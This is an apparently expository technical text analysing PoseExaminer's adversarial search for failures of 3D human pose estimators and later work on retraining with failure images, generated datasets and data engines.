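
### Phase one: looking for large errors

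To avoid impossible bodies, the agents do not choose joint angles directly in phase one. Each agent chooses 32 numbers, which a network called VPoser turns into a pose. VPoser is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each training pose into a few numbers and to rebuild the pose from them. It learned from recorded movement, so most settings of the 32 numbers produce a plausible body. In other words, it serves as a pose prior for the search. Each agent goes through the following steps:

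1. The agent draws a batch of settings from a normal distribution around its current position $\mu$. The standard deviation is about 0.22 in each dimension, and the agent can move anywhere between −2 and 2.
2. VPoser turns each setting into a pose, and the simulator renders it.
3. The estimator predicts the body, and the program measures the error both in the image (2D) and in space (3D).
4. The agent shifts $\mu$ toward the settings that caused larger errors.
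5. It repeats these steps until its 3D error, averaged over ten rounds, exceeds 90 mm. After 300 rounds without success, it gives up.

With 50 images per agent in each round, phase one can use up to 4.8 million images.

Liu and colleagues guide the search with only the 2D error so that the agents do not simply collect poses with ambiguous depth. The stopping rule, however, uses the 3D error.

In the paper's notation, agent $i$ draws its settings $z$ from a policy $\pi_{\omega^i}$ with adjustable parameters $\omega^i$, and maximises

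$$L(\omega^i)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi_{\omega^i}}\big[R(z)\big]+\mathbf 1_{\{i\neq b\}}\,\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[D(\pi_{\omega^i},\pi_{\omega^b})\big],\qquad R(z)=c-err_{2D}(z)$$

The first term is the expected reward, with $c=50$. The second term, weighted by $\gamma=0.2$, rewards distance between the settings of agent $i$ and those of another agent $b$, so that the agents spread out.

The simulator gives the agents no gradient to follow, so they estimate one from their trials. The method is REINFORCE, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. For $K$ trials $z_1,\dots,z_K$, the estimated gradient of the first term is

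$$\nabla_{\omega^i}\hat J=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_{\omega^i}\log\pi_{\omega^i}(z_k)\,\big(R(z_k)-\bar R\big)$$

where $\bar R$ is a running average of recent rewards. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gradient of $\log\pi$ with respect to $\mu$ is $(z_k-\mu)/\sigma^2$. A trial with an above-average reward therefore pulls the mean toward itself, and a trial with a below-average reward pushes it away.

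### The sign of the reward

Read literally, this objective rewards the agents for finding the wrong poses, because maximising $c-err_{2D}$ minimises the error. The constant makes no lasting difference, since it raises every reward and $\bar R$ by the same amount. The pseudocode contains the same reward, so this is more than a misprint in one equation. Ruiz and colleagues, whose team included two of PoseExaminer's three developers, had made the same slip in their work on face recognition. They wanted images with a high loss but defined the reward as the negative loss and maximised it.

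The reward must be $err_{2D}-c$. A search for small errors would not have ended at average errors of 150 mm and more, and Liu and colleagues say in notes on the released code that they aim to find the poses with the largest errors. Minimising the printed objective would not work, because it would correct the first term but make the second draw the agents together.

Another problem with the second term is that the paper never says which agent $b$ is. The term has the same form as one in *Population-Guided Parallel Policy Search for Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Park and Sung, 2020), where several learners work on the same task and $b$ is the one with the best recent results. That method minimises its objective, so the term draws the other learners toward the best one, while a separate rule adjusts the term's weight to keep them some distance apart.

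If $b$ is also the best agent in PoseExaminer, the other agents avoid it but not each other, and several could find the same failure. Liu and colleagues describe agents that all avoid one another, but they do not count the distinct failures. In the released code, they switched off the distance term so that people with few GPUs can run the agents in small groups. With the term off, the variety of failures depends on the starting points and on chance.

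### Phase two: from a pose to a failure region

VPoser is less suitable for measuring how far a failure extends. Equal steps in its 32 numbers do not correspond to equal changes of pose, and it favours the poses in its training data. In phase two, the agents therefore work directly with the 63 joint angles. Starting from a failed pose $\theta^i$, an agent builds a box

$$\theta^i-\phi^i_{low}\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;\theta^i+\phi^i_{up}$$

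where $\phi^i_{low}$ and $\phi^i_{up}$ each hold 63 non-negative numbers, all zero at first.

In each round the agent picks one joint, working outwards from the torso, and one side of the box. It samples poses in which that joint's three angles lie just beyond the current bound, and tests the estimator on them. If even the smallest error in the batch exceeds 90 mm, the agent moves the bound outwards for the angles that give a physically possible pose. "Physically possible" means that the joint stays within its anatomical limits and that no body part passes through another. The next step is

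$$\delta=\min\{0.05,\;0.005+0.001\,(err_{min}-90)\}\ \text{radians}$$

or between 0.3 and 2.9 degrees. The agent thus takes large steps while the errors are far above the threshold and small ones near the edge.

### Measures of robustness and of boundary quality

The success rate is the percentage of agents that find a failure within the allowed number of rounds. Region size is the average length of the diagonal of the boxes:

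$$\text{Region size}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert\phi^i_{up}+\phi^i_{low}\big\rVert_2$$

Lower values of both mean a more robust estimator. Liu and colleagues also report the mean and the largest MPJPE within the regions.

Two further measures check the boundaries of the boxes. For the first, the team draws 200 random poses from each box and calculates the percentage with an error below 90 mm, called Pnae (percentage of non-adversarial examples). A high Pnae would mean that the boxes are too big and include poses the estimator handles acceptably. The second is the smallest MPJPE among the samples. If it were far above 90 mm, the boxes would have stopped growing too early. Drawing 5,000 poses from each box gave almost the same Pnae as drawing 200.

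Pnae is the more convincing check because an agent widens its box one joint at a time, whereas the random samples change all the joints at once. A low Pnae therefore shows that the estimator also fails on combinations the agent never tried. Neither check tests whether the poses are physically possible. An arm and a torso can each stay within their own bounds and still collide when both move.

The smallest error is weak evidence that the boxes have reached their full size, because a single sample out of tens of thousands can determine it. Agents may also run out of rounds before they reach the edge. An agent that divides 300 rounds evenly among the 42 joint bounds, two for each of 21 joints, can move each bound about seven times. That is 0.36 radians at the largest step, which limits the region size to about $2\times0.36\times\sqrt{63}\approx5.7$. The two phases share a limit of 600 rounds,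 so an agent that finds its failure early has more time to widen the region around it, and region size partly reflects how quickly the agent found that failure.

### Results for four estimators

Liu and colleagues tested HMR, SPIN, HMR-EFT and PARE. HMR-EFT is HMR trained with improved pseudo-ground-truth labels, and PARE is designed to cope with hidden body parts. The fourth column below gives the region size in degrees, assuming it is spread equally over the 63 angles.

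| Estimator | Success rate | Region size (radians) | Width per angle | Mean MPJPE in regions (mm) | Largest MPJPE (mm) | Pnae |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMR | 97.5% | 8.521 | 62° | 225.0 | 448.4 | 0.4% |
| SPIN | 95.0% | 5.417 | 39° | 169.6 | 352.7 | 0.9% |
| HMR-EFT | 84.1% | 4.675 | 34° | 161.4 | 337.5 | 1.2% |
| PARE | 75.3% | 3.948 | 28° | 150.1 | 300.8 | 1.3% |

PARE was the most robust of the four estimators, but 241 of the 320 agents still found a failure in it. The smallest errors in the regions were between 82 and 84 mm for all four estimators, slightly below the threshold.

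PARE's region size of 3.948 radians is the length of the region's diagonal across 63 joint angles. If the region were equally wide in every angle, that width would be $w=3.948/\sqrt{63}\approx0.50$ radians, or about 28 degrees. Starting from the region's center, a person could then change every joint angle by up to 14 degrees in either direction, and the estimator would still be wrong almost every time. In practice the widths are probably unequal, because knees and elbows bend mainly in one direction.

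The formula for region size divides by $n$, the number of agents, and the paper does not say whether agents that found no failures count as zero. If they do, the average for successful agents is $3.948/0.753\approx5.2$ radians for PARE, 5.6 for HMR-EFT and 5.7 for SPIN. The three estimators would then have failure regions of nearly the same size, and PARE's advantage would be mostly that fewer agents succeeded against it.

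How alarming a 75% or 95% success rate is depends on the 90 mm threshold for failure. SPIN's average error on the real photographs of 3DPW is 96.9 mm, already above the threshold, and PARE's is 82.0 mm. An agent could therefore succeed with a pose on which these estimators do hardly worse than on ordinary images. The errors within the regions are more informative, since they average 150 mm per joint, nearly twice PARE's average on 3DPW. The worst case was twice the 150 mm average.

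Poor labels may contribute to HMR's failures on unusual poses. When HMR was trained with better labels, the search's success rate fell from 97.5% to 84.1% and the mean error fell from 225 to 161 mm. However, the new labels also added body parameters for photographs that previously had only 2D keypoints, so more supervision may explain part of the improvement.

Ambiguous depth is unlikely to explain how the agents found failures, since they were rewarded only for 2D errors. It could still make the failure regions too large, because phase two tests only the 3D error. A region can therefore grow to include poses for which the estimated joints line up with the image and are wrong only in depth.

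### Body shape and small obstacles

In a second set of experiments, the agents changed the ten SMPL shape numbers, either alone with a fixed random pose or together with the pose. Every agent ended at a very thin or very heavy body. Liu and colleagues measured build as body volume divided by height squared, an approximation of body mass index, and found that PARE's error rose toward both ends of the scale.

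This result is consistent with the lack of obese people in studio datasets such as Human3.6M. It does not show at what weight PARE becomes unreliable, because if the error rises steadily with weight, even slightly, a search will end at the heaviest body it can reach. A plot of error against build for bodies sampled without the search would be a better way to find that weight, since the agents spent most of their trials near the extremes.

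To test occlusion, Liu and colleagues let each agent place and rotate a small patch in front of the person while searching for a pose. Against PARE, the agents' success rate rose from 75.3% to 94.5%, and the region size rose from 3.9 to 5.5 radians. Against HMR-EFT, every agent succeeded, and the region size rose from 4.7 to 7.7 radians.

One hidden joint cannot account for most of these errors, although some error at that joint may be unavoidable. In a skeleton of 24 joints, a hidden wrist that is 300 mm off adds only 12.5 mm to the MPJPE, so an average of more than 90 mm requires large errors at other joints too. Liu and colleagues infer that the estimators fill in hidden parts from the distribution of poses in their training data, which works only for familiar poses. The agents put the patch where it did the most harm, so the results don't apply to an obstacle in a random place.

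### Camera angle

Turning the rendered body has the same effect as moving the camera around it. The table below gives PARE's results when the agents could rotate the body within certain limits as well as change its pose:

| Permitted rotation | Success rate | Region size (radians) | Mean MPJPE in regions (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 3.822 | 150.8 |
| To the left or right, up to 45° | 75.5% | 3.687 | 144.3 |
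| To the left or right, up to 90° | 80.3% | 4.024 | 158.3 |
| To the left or right, up to 180° | 90.4% | 5.041 | 175.8 |
| Camera angle up or down, up to 45° | 93.2% | 5.868 | 177.6 |
| Camera angle up or down, up to 90° | 96.2% | 6.904 | 214.6 |
| Sideways tilt, up to 45° | 88.2% | 4.756 | 170.6 |
| Sideways tilt, up to 90° | 92.7% | 5.131 | 175.4 |

With 320 independent agents, a success rate near 75% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable from each other and from the 75.3% in the main experiment. Turning the camera up to 45 degrees to the side makes no measurable difference, but tilting it up or down by the same angle raises the success rate by 19 points. Many installed cameras look down from a ceiling or a high wall. The simulator has no floor, so a sideways tilt of 90 degrees looks the same as a person lying across the image,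 and the last row is therefore relevant to fall detection and patient monitoring.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the pose search with different textures, lighting and backgrounds, changing one at a time. The search's success rate against PARE ranged from 74.2% to 88.2% across five textures and reached 96.1% in front of a crowd, where the mean error in the regions it found was 228 mm. Extra-bright light had not affected PARE's average error on the rendered copy of 3DPW, but it raised the search's success rate from 78.9% to 87.4%. Brightness may matter only for poses that are already hard, which an average over everyday poses would not show.

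### One factor takes over

PoseExaminer has trouble with combinations of factors, although finding them was the main argument for automated search. When the agents could change both the body's rotation and its pose without limits, the rotation soon reached an extreme, with the person upside down and nearly facing away from the camera. The agents had not yet explored many poses by then, so the resulting failures revealed little about the poses.

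This follows from how the search works. Each agent moves in the direction that raises the error fastest, and changing the camera angle by a few degrees moves every joint in the image, while bending the elbow by a few degrees moves only the hand. Liu and colleagues responded by limiting the rotation and studying one direction at a time. The limits exclude the worst viewpoints, but the agents may still have moved straight to the largest angles allowed. Many of the failures with a camera angle of up to 45 degrees may therefore have occurred close to 45 degrees, and the table can't show how PARE does at 20.

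One remedy would be to run separate pose searches with the camera fixed at 10, 20 and 30 degrees. This would resemble the controlled experiments described earlier, but with a search for hard poses in each condition. The experiments with different textures and lights already use this design.

### How realistic the poses are

The paper describes the failures as realistic poses, some of them common in everyday life. In the notes on the released code, however, Liu and colleagues warn that the poses "may appear quite unusual". They explain that the test conditions are so easy that the estimators make large errors only on unusual poses, and that the search looks for the largest errors, requiring only that the poses be physically possible.

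VPoser constrains the search only loosely. It is a variational autoencoder, which learns to spread its training poses roughly like a standard normal distribution, so a typical pose lies about $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$ from the centre of the 32-dimensional space. The agents can set every coordinate to 2 or −2, which puts a pose $2\sqrt{32}\approx11.3$ from the centre. This is well beyond the threshold that Liu and colleagues used to pick extreme dance poses for their cAIST-EXT test set, which required more than 15 of the 32 coordinates to exceed 1.

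In phase two the agents no longer use VPoser. The remaining tests cover joint limits and collisions but not balance, so a pose in which a standing person would topple over can pass. This is an advantage for some purposes, such as fall detection, because people who are falling are out of balance.

The best evidence on realism comes from an extra experiment in which Liu and colleagues limited PARE's joint angles to ranges that cover 20%, 50% or 100% of the poses in AMASS:

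| Permitted joint range | Region size (radians) | Width per angle | Mean MPJPE in regions (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of AMASS poses | 1.738 | 13° | 114.1 |
| 50% of AMASS poses | 2.649 | 19° | 130.7 |
| 100% of AMASS poses | 3.212 | 23° | 139.2 |
| Physical limits only | 3.948 | 28° | 150.1 |

PARE still fails when every joint stays within a very common range, so its failures do not require an extreme angle at any one joint. But the mean error there is smaller, at 114 mm, which is not far above the threshold. The shrinking regions are harder to interpret, because a region cannot extend past the permitted range and would get smaller even if failures were just as common. Success rates would have been more useful, but Liu and colleagues do not report them for these runs.

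A pose can also be rare even when each of its joint angles is common. People often raise the left arm, twist the torso or stand on one leg, but they rarely do all three while looking over a shoulder. Limiting each joint separately does not exclude such combinations. Comparing each failed pose with its nearest neighbour in AMASS, a collection of motion-capture data, would show how far it is from recorded human poses.

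According to the code's notes, users can get more normal-looking failures by narrowing the joint ranges or by stopping an agent as soon as its error passes 90 or 120 mm. The published pseudocode already stops at 90 mm, but the released program apparently keeps searching for larger errors by default, so it may produce stranger poses than the pseudocode would.

### Whether the failures carry over to photographs

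The direct evidence that particular failures also occur in photographs is a visual comparison. Liu and colleagues took failures of SPIN and PARE, searched cAIST-EXT for dancers in similar poses, and showed two groups of matching images. The estimators made similar mistakes on the real and the rendered people.

The matches were few, and Liu and colleagues selected them by eye. Both estimators also average well over 100 mm of error on cAIST-EXT, so almost any dance pose from this set would probably have a large error, whether or not the search had found a similar pose. The resemblance between the mistakes is better evidence, because a high average error alone would not explain why the same limb is in the same wrong place. To settle the matter, one could take a random selection of failures, find the closest real pose to each, and compare how often the error exceeds 90 mm on those poses and on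 other real poses of similar difficulty.

Ruiz and colleagues put the requirement for such a transfer into a formula. If $x_s$ is a simulated image and $x_r$ a real one made under matching conditions, and $L$ is the network's loss on each, then

$$\mathbb P\big[\,|L(x_s)-L(x_r)|<\varepsilon\,\big]>\theta$$

should hold for a small $\varepsilon$ and a $\theta$ close to 1. This concerns individual images, so similar average errors on real and rendered copies of a dataset are not enough. Ruiz and colleagues call the condition a moderately strong assumption.

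They also tested the condition by giving networks a known weakness. They trained one face recognition network on about 491,000 real photographs, a second on the same collection without faces turned far to the left, and a third without faces turned far to the right. On rendered faces of 25 people, each weakened network did worse mainly on faces turned to the side missing from its training data, so the simulator had exposed a gap that came from real photographs.

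The same experiment would work for bodies. Someone could train an estimator on data with no kneeling people, run PoseExaminer on the estimator, and see whether the agents gather at kneeling poses. Liu and colleagues do not report such a test. Their other evidence is that retraining on the failures lowers the error on real images (see the next section).

### Existence and frequency

A search can establish that an estimator fails on some poses. How often people meet those failures is a different matter. Let $e(\theta)$ be the error on pose $\theta$, $T$ the threshold, $\Theta$ the set of permitted poses and $p(\theta)$ the distribution of poses where the estimator is in use. A search asks whether

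$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta}e(\theta)>T$$

whereas the failure rate is

$$P_{fail}=\int \mathbf 1\big[e(\theta)>T\big]\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

PoseExaminer does not use the distribution $p$, which does not appear in the first expression. Its search therefore gives the same result for a mechanic who reaches under a chassis all day and for an office worker, though the mechanic may spend hours in a region of poses that the office worker never enters.

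The 75.3% success rate against PARE is the share of starting points from which an agent reached a failure within 300 rounds, not the share of poses that PARE gets wrong. If failures made up only one pose in a million but the error rose gradually toward them from every side, nearly every agent would still succeed. The 79 agents that found nothing do not prove that the poses near them are safe, because a longer search might have found a failure.

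Region size is also a poor measure of how often failures occur. If each of the 63 angles could vary over 90 degrees and a region covered 28 degrees of each, the region would fill $(28/90)^{63}\approx10^{-32}$ of the space. Even billions of such regions would fill a negligible part of it. Failures could still be frequent among real poses, because those also occupy only a tiny part of the space, and the regions may overlap with that part.

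To estimate how often an estimator fails, a tester has to sample poses from a stated source without steering toward errors. Kister and colleagues' STAGE audit comes closer to this, with 1,500 poses from AMASS. PARE's average error on the audit's base images was 118.8 mm, which suggests that errors above 90 mm are common among varied poses real people have taken, although flaws in the generated images account for some of the error. Because the team chose the poses for variety, the result isn't a failure rate for a workplace or a hospital, which would require poses recorded there.

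Liu and colleagues argue that in applications such as self-driving cars, the worst cases can matter more than the average. This is a good reason to search for failures, since a random sample of a few thousand poses may contain none of the rare ones that cause the largest errors. After the search, someone who knows the application can judge which failures a user is likely to encounter. A failure on a crouching child at a kerb would warrant action even if nobody knew how often it happened.

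### Newer estimators

The four estimators date from 2018 to 2021, and no published PoseExaminer results appear to exist for later ones such as HMR 2.0, CameraHMR, NLF or SAM 3D Body. There are few technical obstacles to testing these, because the search needs only an estimator's output and the released code builds on MMHuman3D, a public library of estimators. The computing demands are moderate. The published setup runs 40 agents at once on eight graphics processors with 24 GB of memory each, and smaller groups of agents can run one after another. In related work, *PoseGen* learns to generate poses and images that maximise a given estimator's error, but its purpose is to supply training data.

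Judging by other tests, a search would almost certainly still find failures. SAM 3D Body's average error is 111 mm on the poses that Yang and colleagues class as very hard, so its error on many of them must exceed PoseExaminer's threshold without any search. In the STAGE audit, NLF-L's average error on the base images was 92 mm.

It is unknown whether the failure regions have become smaller and rarer or have only moved to stranger poses. A new run with the old settings would allow a direct comparison with PARE. The 90 mm threshold would also be more meaningful than it was for SPIN, because SAM 3D Body's average error on 3DPW is 54.8 mm, well below the threshold.

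## Retraining on the failures that tests find

Retraining an estimator on its failures may fix them, and the result is evidence of what caused them. If an estimator stops failing on kneeling people after training on images of kneeling people, a shortage of such images was at least part of the cause. If it still fails, the cause may be something else, such as ambiguous depth, or the new images may have been too few or too unlike photographs.

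This inference needs a control, because new training images rarely differ from the old ones only in pose. They usually also have different clothes, different backgrounds and more exact labels. In their work with PoseExaminer, Liu and colleagues include one such control by retraining on random poses instead of failures.

### Fine-tuning with PoseExaminer

Liu and colleagues started from trained versions of SPIN, HMR-EFT and PARE and continued their training, which is called fine-tuning. Each round had three steps:

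1. Forty agents searched for failures of the network as it stood at that point.
2. The program drew 500 poses from each failure region, rendered them, and added the images to a pool that grew from round to round.
3. The network trained for one epoch on a mixture of the pool $\mathcal F$ and its original training data $\mathcal T$.

With $\ell(x)$ as the training error on image $x$, the network minimised on average

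$$(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal T}[\ell(x)]+\epsilon\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal F}[\ell(x)],\qquad \epsilon=0.1$$

so one training image in ten showed a discovered failure. The team also cut the learning rate to 5% of its original value. Small steps and a large share of old data both help to keep a network from forgetting ordinary poses while it learns strange ones.

The searches became harder over time. In the first two epochs, the agents had to stay close to common poses, an error of 80 mm counted as a failure, and the rendered person could not turn left or right. The next two epochs used the settings of the robustness tests. After that, the agents could reach much rarer poses and turn the person up to 72 degrees to either side. The person also appeared in front of confusing backgrounds and wore clothes that made the limbs hard to tell apart.

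All three networks improved on real images. Their MPJPE fell by 4 to 5 mm on 3DPW and by 9 to 12 mm on 40,000 random frames from the cleaned AIST++ dance data. The table shows PARE's errors in millimetres after training with different kinds of added images. The last row is the full easy-to-hard schedule.

| Images added | Agents' success | 3DPW, MPJPE | 3DPW, PA-MPJPE | Dance, MPJPE | Dance, PA-MPJPE |
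|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 81.8 | 50.8 | 99.2 | 62.4 |
| Random poses | 69.5% | 79.8 | 50.2 | 95.1 | 62.4 |
| Failures from easy searches | 65.4% | 74.4 | 47.9 | 105.1 | 60.0 |
| Failures from hard searches | 46.7% | 81.2 | 48.5 | 86.9 | 59.0 |
| Failures, easy to hard | 48.4% | 77.5 | 48.0 | 87.4 | 59.8 |

### What the search contributed

Retraining with the easy-to-hard schedule lowered the agents' success rate from 75.3% to 48.4%. This drop is less independent evidence than the results on real images, because the training data and the test came from the same search method, renderer and pose prior. But new agents searched for new failures in the retrained network, so the test measured more than memory of the training examples. Exposure to rendered people probably explains little of the drop, since retraining on random poses lowered the success rate only to 69.5%, and with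 320 agents a difference that small could be due to chance. The result applies only to rendered people, and about 155 of the 320 agents still found a failure.

The photographs in 3DPW and AIST++ are better evidence because they were not made with PoseExaminer. They are still an imperfect test, because Liu and colleagues seem to have known the test results when they settled on the schedule. They describe the easy settings as working well for 3DPW and the hard settings as working well for dance.

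Random poses alone improved PARE's MPJPE by 2 mm on 3DPW and 4 mm on the dance images. The easy-to-hard schedule improved it by 4.4 and 11.7 mm. If the random images were otherwise comparable, choosing failures accounts for about half of the schedule's gain on 3DPW and two thirds of its gain on dance.

However, most of the gain on dance images disappears after Procrustes alignment. MPJPE fell by 11.7 mm but PA-MPJPE by only 2.6 mm, so the network mainly improved its estimate of the body's orientation or size. This is surprising because the method searches for difficult articulated poses.

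The easy searches raised PARE's MPJPE on dance images from 99.2 to 105.1 mm but lowered its PA-MPJPE from 62.4 to 60.0 mm. The easy and hard searches differ by 18 mm on these images before alignment, but by only 1 mm after it. The likely reason is that everyone in the easy images faces the camera. This suits 3DPW, where most people do too, but the AIST++ cameras surround the dancers. PARE probably learned more about joints from the easy images, but also learned a false rule about which way people face. Liu and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the network's limited capacity and expect larger models to benefit more. Reporting the error in facing direction separately would help decide between the two explanations.

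Body size could also explain some of the improvement. AIST++ has no labels for body shape, so its reference bodies all have average proportions. If the rendered people also had an average build, as in the main robustness test, fine-tuning could have lowered MPJPE simply by making PARE predict average bodies more often. That would fit the result of fine-tuning on random poses, which lowered MPJPE on dance by 4 mm but left PA-MPJPE unchanged.

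PA-MPJPE is therefore the fairer measure of whether missing poses caused the errors. By this measure, missing poses caused some of the errors. Retraining on the failure images improved the articulated pose on dance frames, while retraining on random images with equally exact labels and the same rendered look did not. But the improvement was about 4% of the original error, and under 3% on the extreme dance poses of cAIST-EXT, where the error fell from 72.7 to 70.7 mm. The remaining error may have other causes, including errors in the AIST++ labels, or there may have been too little training on the failure images.

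### Training on generated images

Rendered bodies with painted clothes can add poses but little variety in appearance. Image generators have the opposite strength. Kister and colleagues trained HMR and PARE on images from STAGE, their audit toolkit, and compared the results with training on BEDLAM, a computer-graphics dataset that artists built with simulated clothing. The generated images used BEDLAM's own body poses, so the comparison concerns mainly appearance and the accuracy of the labels. The figures are MPJPE in millimetres on real videos:

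| Training images | HMR on 3DPW | HMR on EMDB | PARE on 3DPW | PARE on EMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics only | 75.1 | 96.6 | 76.2 | 98.6 |
| STAGE only | 76.2 | 96.7 | 75.4 | 97.3 |
| Both | 72.8 | 91.6 | 72.9 | 92.7 |

Using either set alone gave about the same error, and combining them lowered it by 2 to 6 mm. Since the two sets contain the same poses, the gain probably came from a wider range of clothes, people and places. This supports the view that training data is too narrow in appearance as well as in pose.

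Networks trained only on STAGE's generated images were less precise on EMDB than those trained only on graphics, with PA-MPJPE 1.7 mm higher for PARE and 3.5 mm higher for HMR. The generator doesn't always place limbs exactly as instructed, so some labels are slightly wrong. Kister and colleagues also conclude that generated images add diversity and graphics add precision. The comparison measures average accuracy rather than PDP, so it can't show whether training on generated images of coats also made a network less sensitive to coats.

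*PoseDreamer* applies this approach on a larger scale and selects difficult cases. Its developers first generated a random set of images and trained an estimator on them. They then trained a second, much simpler model to predict from the body parameters alone how badly that estimator would do. This let them rank a large stock of poses by difficulty and generate images only for the hardest. They kept 500,000 of the 800,000 images they generated, and the process used 6,700 hours of GPU time.

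Half a million generated images are of little use for training if the poses in them don't match their labels, so the developers put much of their work into alignment. They generated four images for each body and caption, used a 2D detector to rank them by how well the joints matched, and trained the generator to produce images more like the higher-ranked ones. The average similarity score rose from 0.874 to 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match. They also filtered out images that scored under 0.8 and images in which the head pointed more than 25 degrees away from its label.

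The developers measured the value of each step by leaving it out and retraining. The figures are per-vertex errors in millimetres on three real test sets. UBody has videos of everyday situations, EgoBody shows people interacting indoors, and EHF has 100 varied poses in a laboratory.

| Training set | UBody | EgoBody | EHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 104.4 | 128.0 | 95.1 |
| Without selection of hard poses | 107.9 | 131.2 | 95.4 |
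| Without motion-capture poses | 105.3 | 133.0 | 103.5 |
| Without filtering | 111.1 | 130.7 | 95.4 |

Selecting hard poses reduced the error by about 3 mm on two test sets and hardly at all on the third. The motion-capture poses from AMASS made the biggest difference on EHF, the set with the most varied poses, where leaving them out raised the error by 8.5 mm. This again fits the explanation that poses missing from the training data cause errors.

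The other poses in *PoseDreamer* came from running two existing estimators on web photographs. The estimators' mistakes do not become wrong labels, because the generator draws a new picture to match the estimated body, but they can leave gaps in the training set. If both estimators mistake an upside-down gymnast for someone standing, the new picture shows someone standing, and the training set gains no upside-down pose. The AMASS poses fill some of these gaps.

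A network trained on *PoseDreamer* images had a much lower error on UBody than one trained on BEDLAM (98 mm against 146 mm), but a higher error on EgoBody (120 mm against 110 mm). Differences like these are sensitive to the training recipe. A larger network trained on 750,000 images from the two datasets had an MPJPE on 3DPW of 100.1 mm when each dataset supplied half the images, and 88.5 mm when *PoseDreamer* supplied two thirds. That difference is larger than the change that selecting hard poses produced on any test set, so a single retraining run with one mixture is weak evidence about a dataset's value.

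### Yoga and gymnastics

The generator is least reliable on the poses for which training data is scarcest. It learned to follow body parameters from ordinary photographs and graphics, with no yoga images, and it sometimes deforms bodies in yoga poses. The filter for joint positions passed 60.1% of the generated yoga images, compared with 77.7% of the usual mixture. Because the filter checks positions in only two dimensions, it can pass an image in which a leg that should be straight bends toward the camera.

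Although the generated yoga images were imperfect, adding them to the training data lowered the error on real yoga photographs from 199.6 to 171.1 mm, according to *PoseDreamer*. This 14% reduction is good evidence that missing yoga poses were part of the problem. But an average error of 17 cm is still far too large for any use that depends on limb position.

Results on athletics and gymnastics were similarly uneven. The developers fine-tuned an estimator for each of six sports with about 100 real photographs and about 300 generated ones. After fine-tuning, the estimator placed 85% of keypoints correctly for gymnasts on the balance beam but only 45% on the uneven bars. Training with images from an earlier generator, Diffusion-HPC, did no better on the bars (44%), although that generator started from real photographs of the sport. Better images of the same few poses may therefore not be enough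 for some movements.

### SAM 3D Body's data engine

The developers of SAM 3D Body looked for real photographs of difficult cases instead of generating them. The process, which Yang and colleagues call a data engine, works in a loop:

1. Developers run the current estimator on images that already have labels and look at those with the largest keypoint errors.
2. They describe each problem in a few words.
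3. These words and images become a prompt for a vision-language model, a network that takes pictures and text together. It searches tens of millions of photographs for similar cases.
4. Annotators correct the joint positions in the selected photographs and mark joints that they cannot place, for example because an object covers half of the joint.
5. The estimator trains on the new images, and the developers look for its remaining failures.

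The search covers hidden limbs, people handling tools, bad lighting, people very near to the camera or far from it, and unusual poses such as acrobatics. A simulator would need separate models of objects, crowds and lamps to produce the same range. The engine also finds only scenes that a camera has recorded, whereas PoseExaminer can produce poses that nobody adopts.

Searching photographs for failures also has limits. It finds only failures in images that someone has already labelled, so developers can't describe a problem that never occurs there. Some failures are also hard to put into words. "Person doing a handstand" makes a good prompt, but an estimator may fail only when the torso twists by 30 degrees while the left arm crosses it. PoseExaminer can find that combination and report it in joint angles. Errors in depth can also go unnoticed, because hand-labelled photographs have only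 2D keypoints, and a wrist placed too near or too far along the line of sight still projects onto its label.

The other big difference is where the labels come from. A simulator generates exact labels automatically, while the engine needs trained annotators to mark the 2D joints and a program to fit the 3D body. Because the fit starts from the estimator's prediction, the 3D labels can keep some of the estimator's errors.

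Yang and colleagues credit the engine for much of SAM 3D Body's improvement on inverted bodies and splits. Comparing the model with earlier estimators cannot test this claim, because its design and other training data are also new. The leave-one-out experiment is a better test. On SA1B-Hard, the full model led NLF by 10.1 points, and the version trained without photographs from that source led by 6.6. Omitting those photographs thus cut the lead by about a third, which could reflect the engine's contribution if they include most of what it found. The effect on inverted bodies could be larger than the overall score shows. A decisive test would replace the selected photographs with the same number of random ones, as Liu and colleagues did with poses.

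### Trimming loose clothing

ClothHMR, from Gao and colleagues, uses a network to trim loose clothing to the body's outline before estimating the body. The network learned this from pairs of pictures showing a clothed person and the bare body in the same pose. The pairs came from 100,000 synthetic figures and 525 scans of college students in everyday clothes.

A fitting program then adjusts an SMPL body until its joints, depth and outline match those that a large vision model extracts from the trimmed image. The ablation tests show how much each part contributes. TokenHMR is an earlier regression network, and the figures are MPJPE in millimetres:

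| Method | THuman2.0 | EMDB |
|---|---|---|
| TokenHMR, original images | 58.1 | 79.8 |
| TokenHMR, trimmed images | 56.1 | 73.3 |
| ClothHMR without trimming | 68.5 | 87.4 |
| ClothHMR with weaker vision models | 61.4 | 78.7 |
| ClothHMR | 46.9 | 71.7 |

Trimming lowers error on THuman2.0 by 21.6 mm for ClothHMR but by only 2 mm for TokenHMR. This is likely because ClothHMR fits the body to an outline, so without trimming it enlarges the body to fill loose clothing. TokenHMR does not fit its output to an outline. Much of the 21.6 mm reduction therefore probably comes from correcting a weakness in ClothHMR's fitting, and does not measure how much loose clothing harms estimators in general.

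The result for TokenHMR on EMDB is more convincing because trimming lowered its error by 6.5 mm even though the trimming network had not trained on videos from that source and nobody had adapted TokenHMR to trimmed images. On THuman2.0, by contrast, ClothHMR had an advantage because its trimming network and vision model had both trained on other scans from the same collection.

ClothHMR still fails on unusual poses and on very obese people. Gao and colleagues attribute these failures to the limits of SMPL. This is reasonable for extreme body shapes, but SMPL can represent almost any combination of joint rotations, so the failures on unusual poses seem at least as likely to come from a shortage of such poses in the training data.

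### Adaptation during use

All of these repairs happen before deployment. An alternative is to adjust the estimator to the images it receives in use, which would help with a new camera or an unforeseen uniform. DynaBOA, for example, keeps updating a mesh-recovery network while it processes a video. It has no 3D labels for the new frames, so it relies on 2D keypoints and on consistency from one frame to the next.

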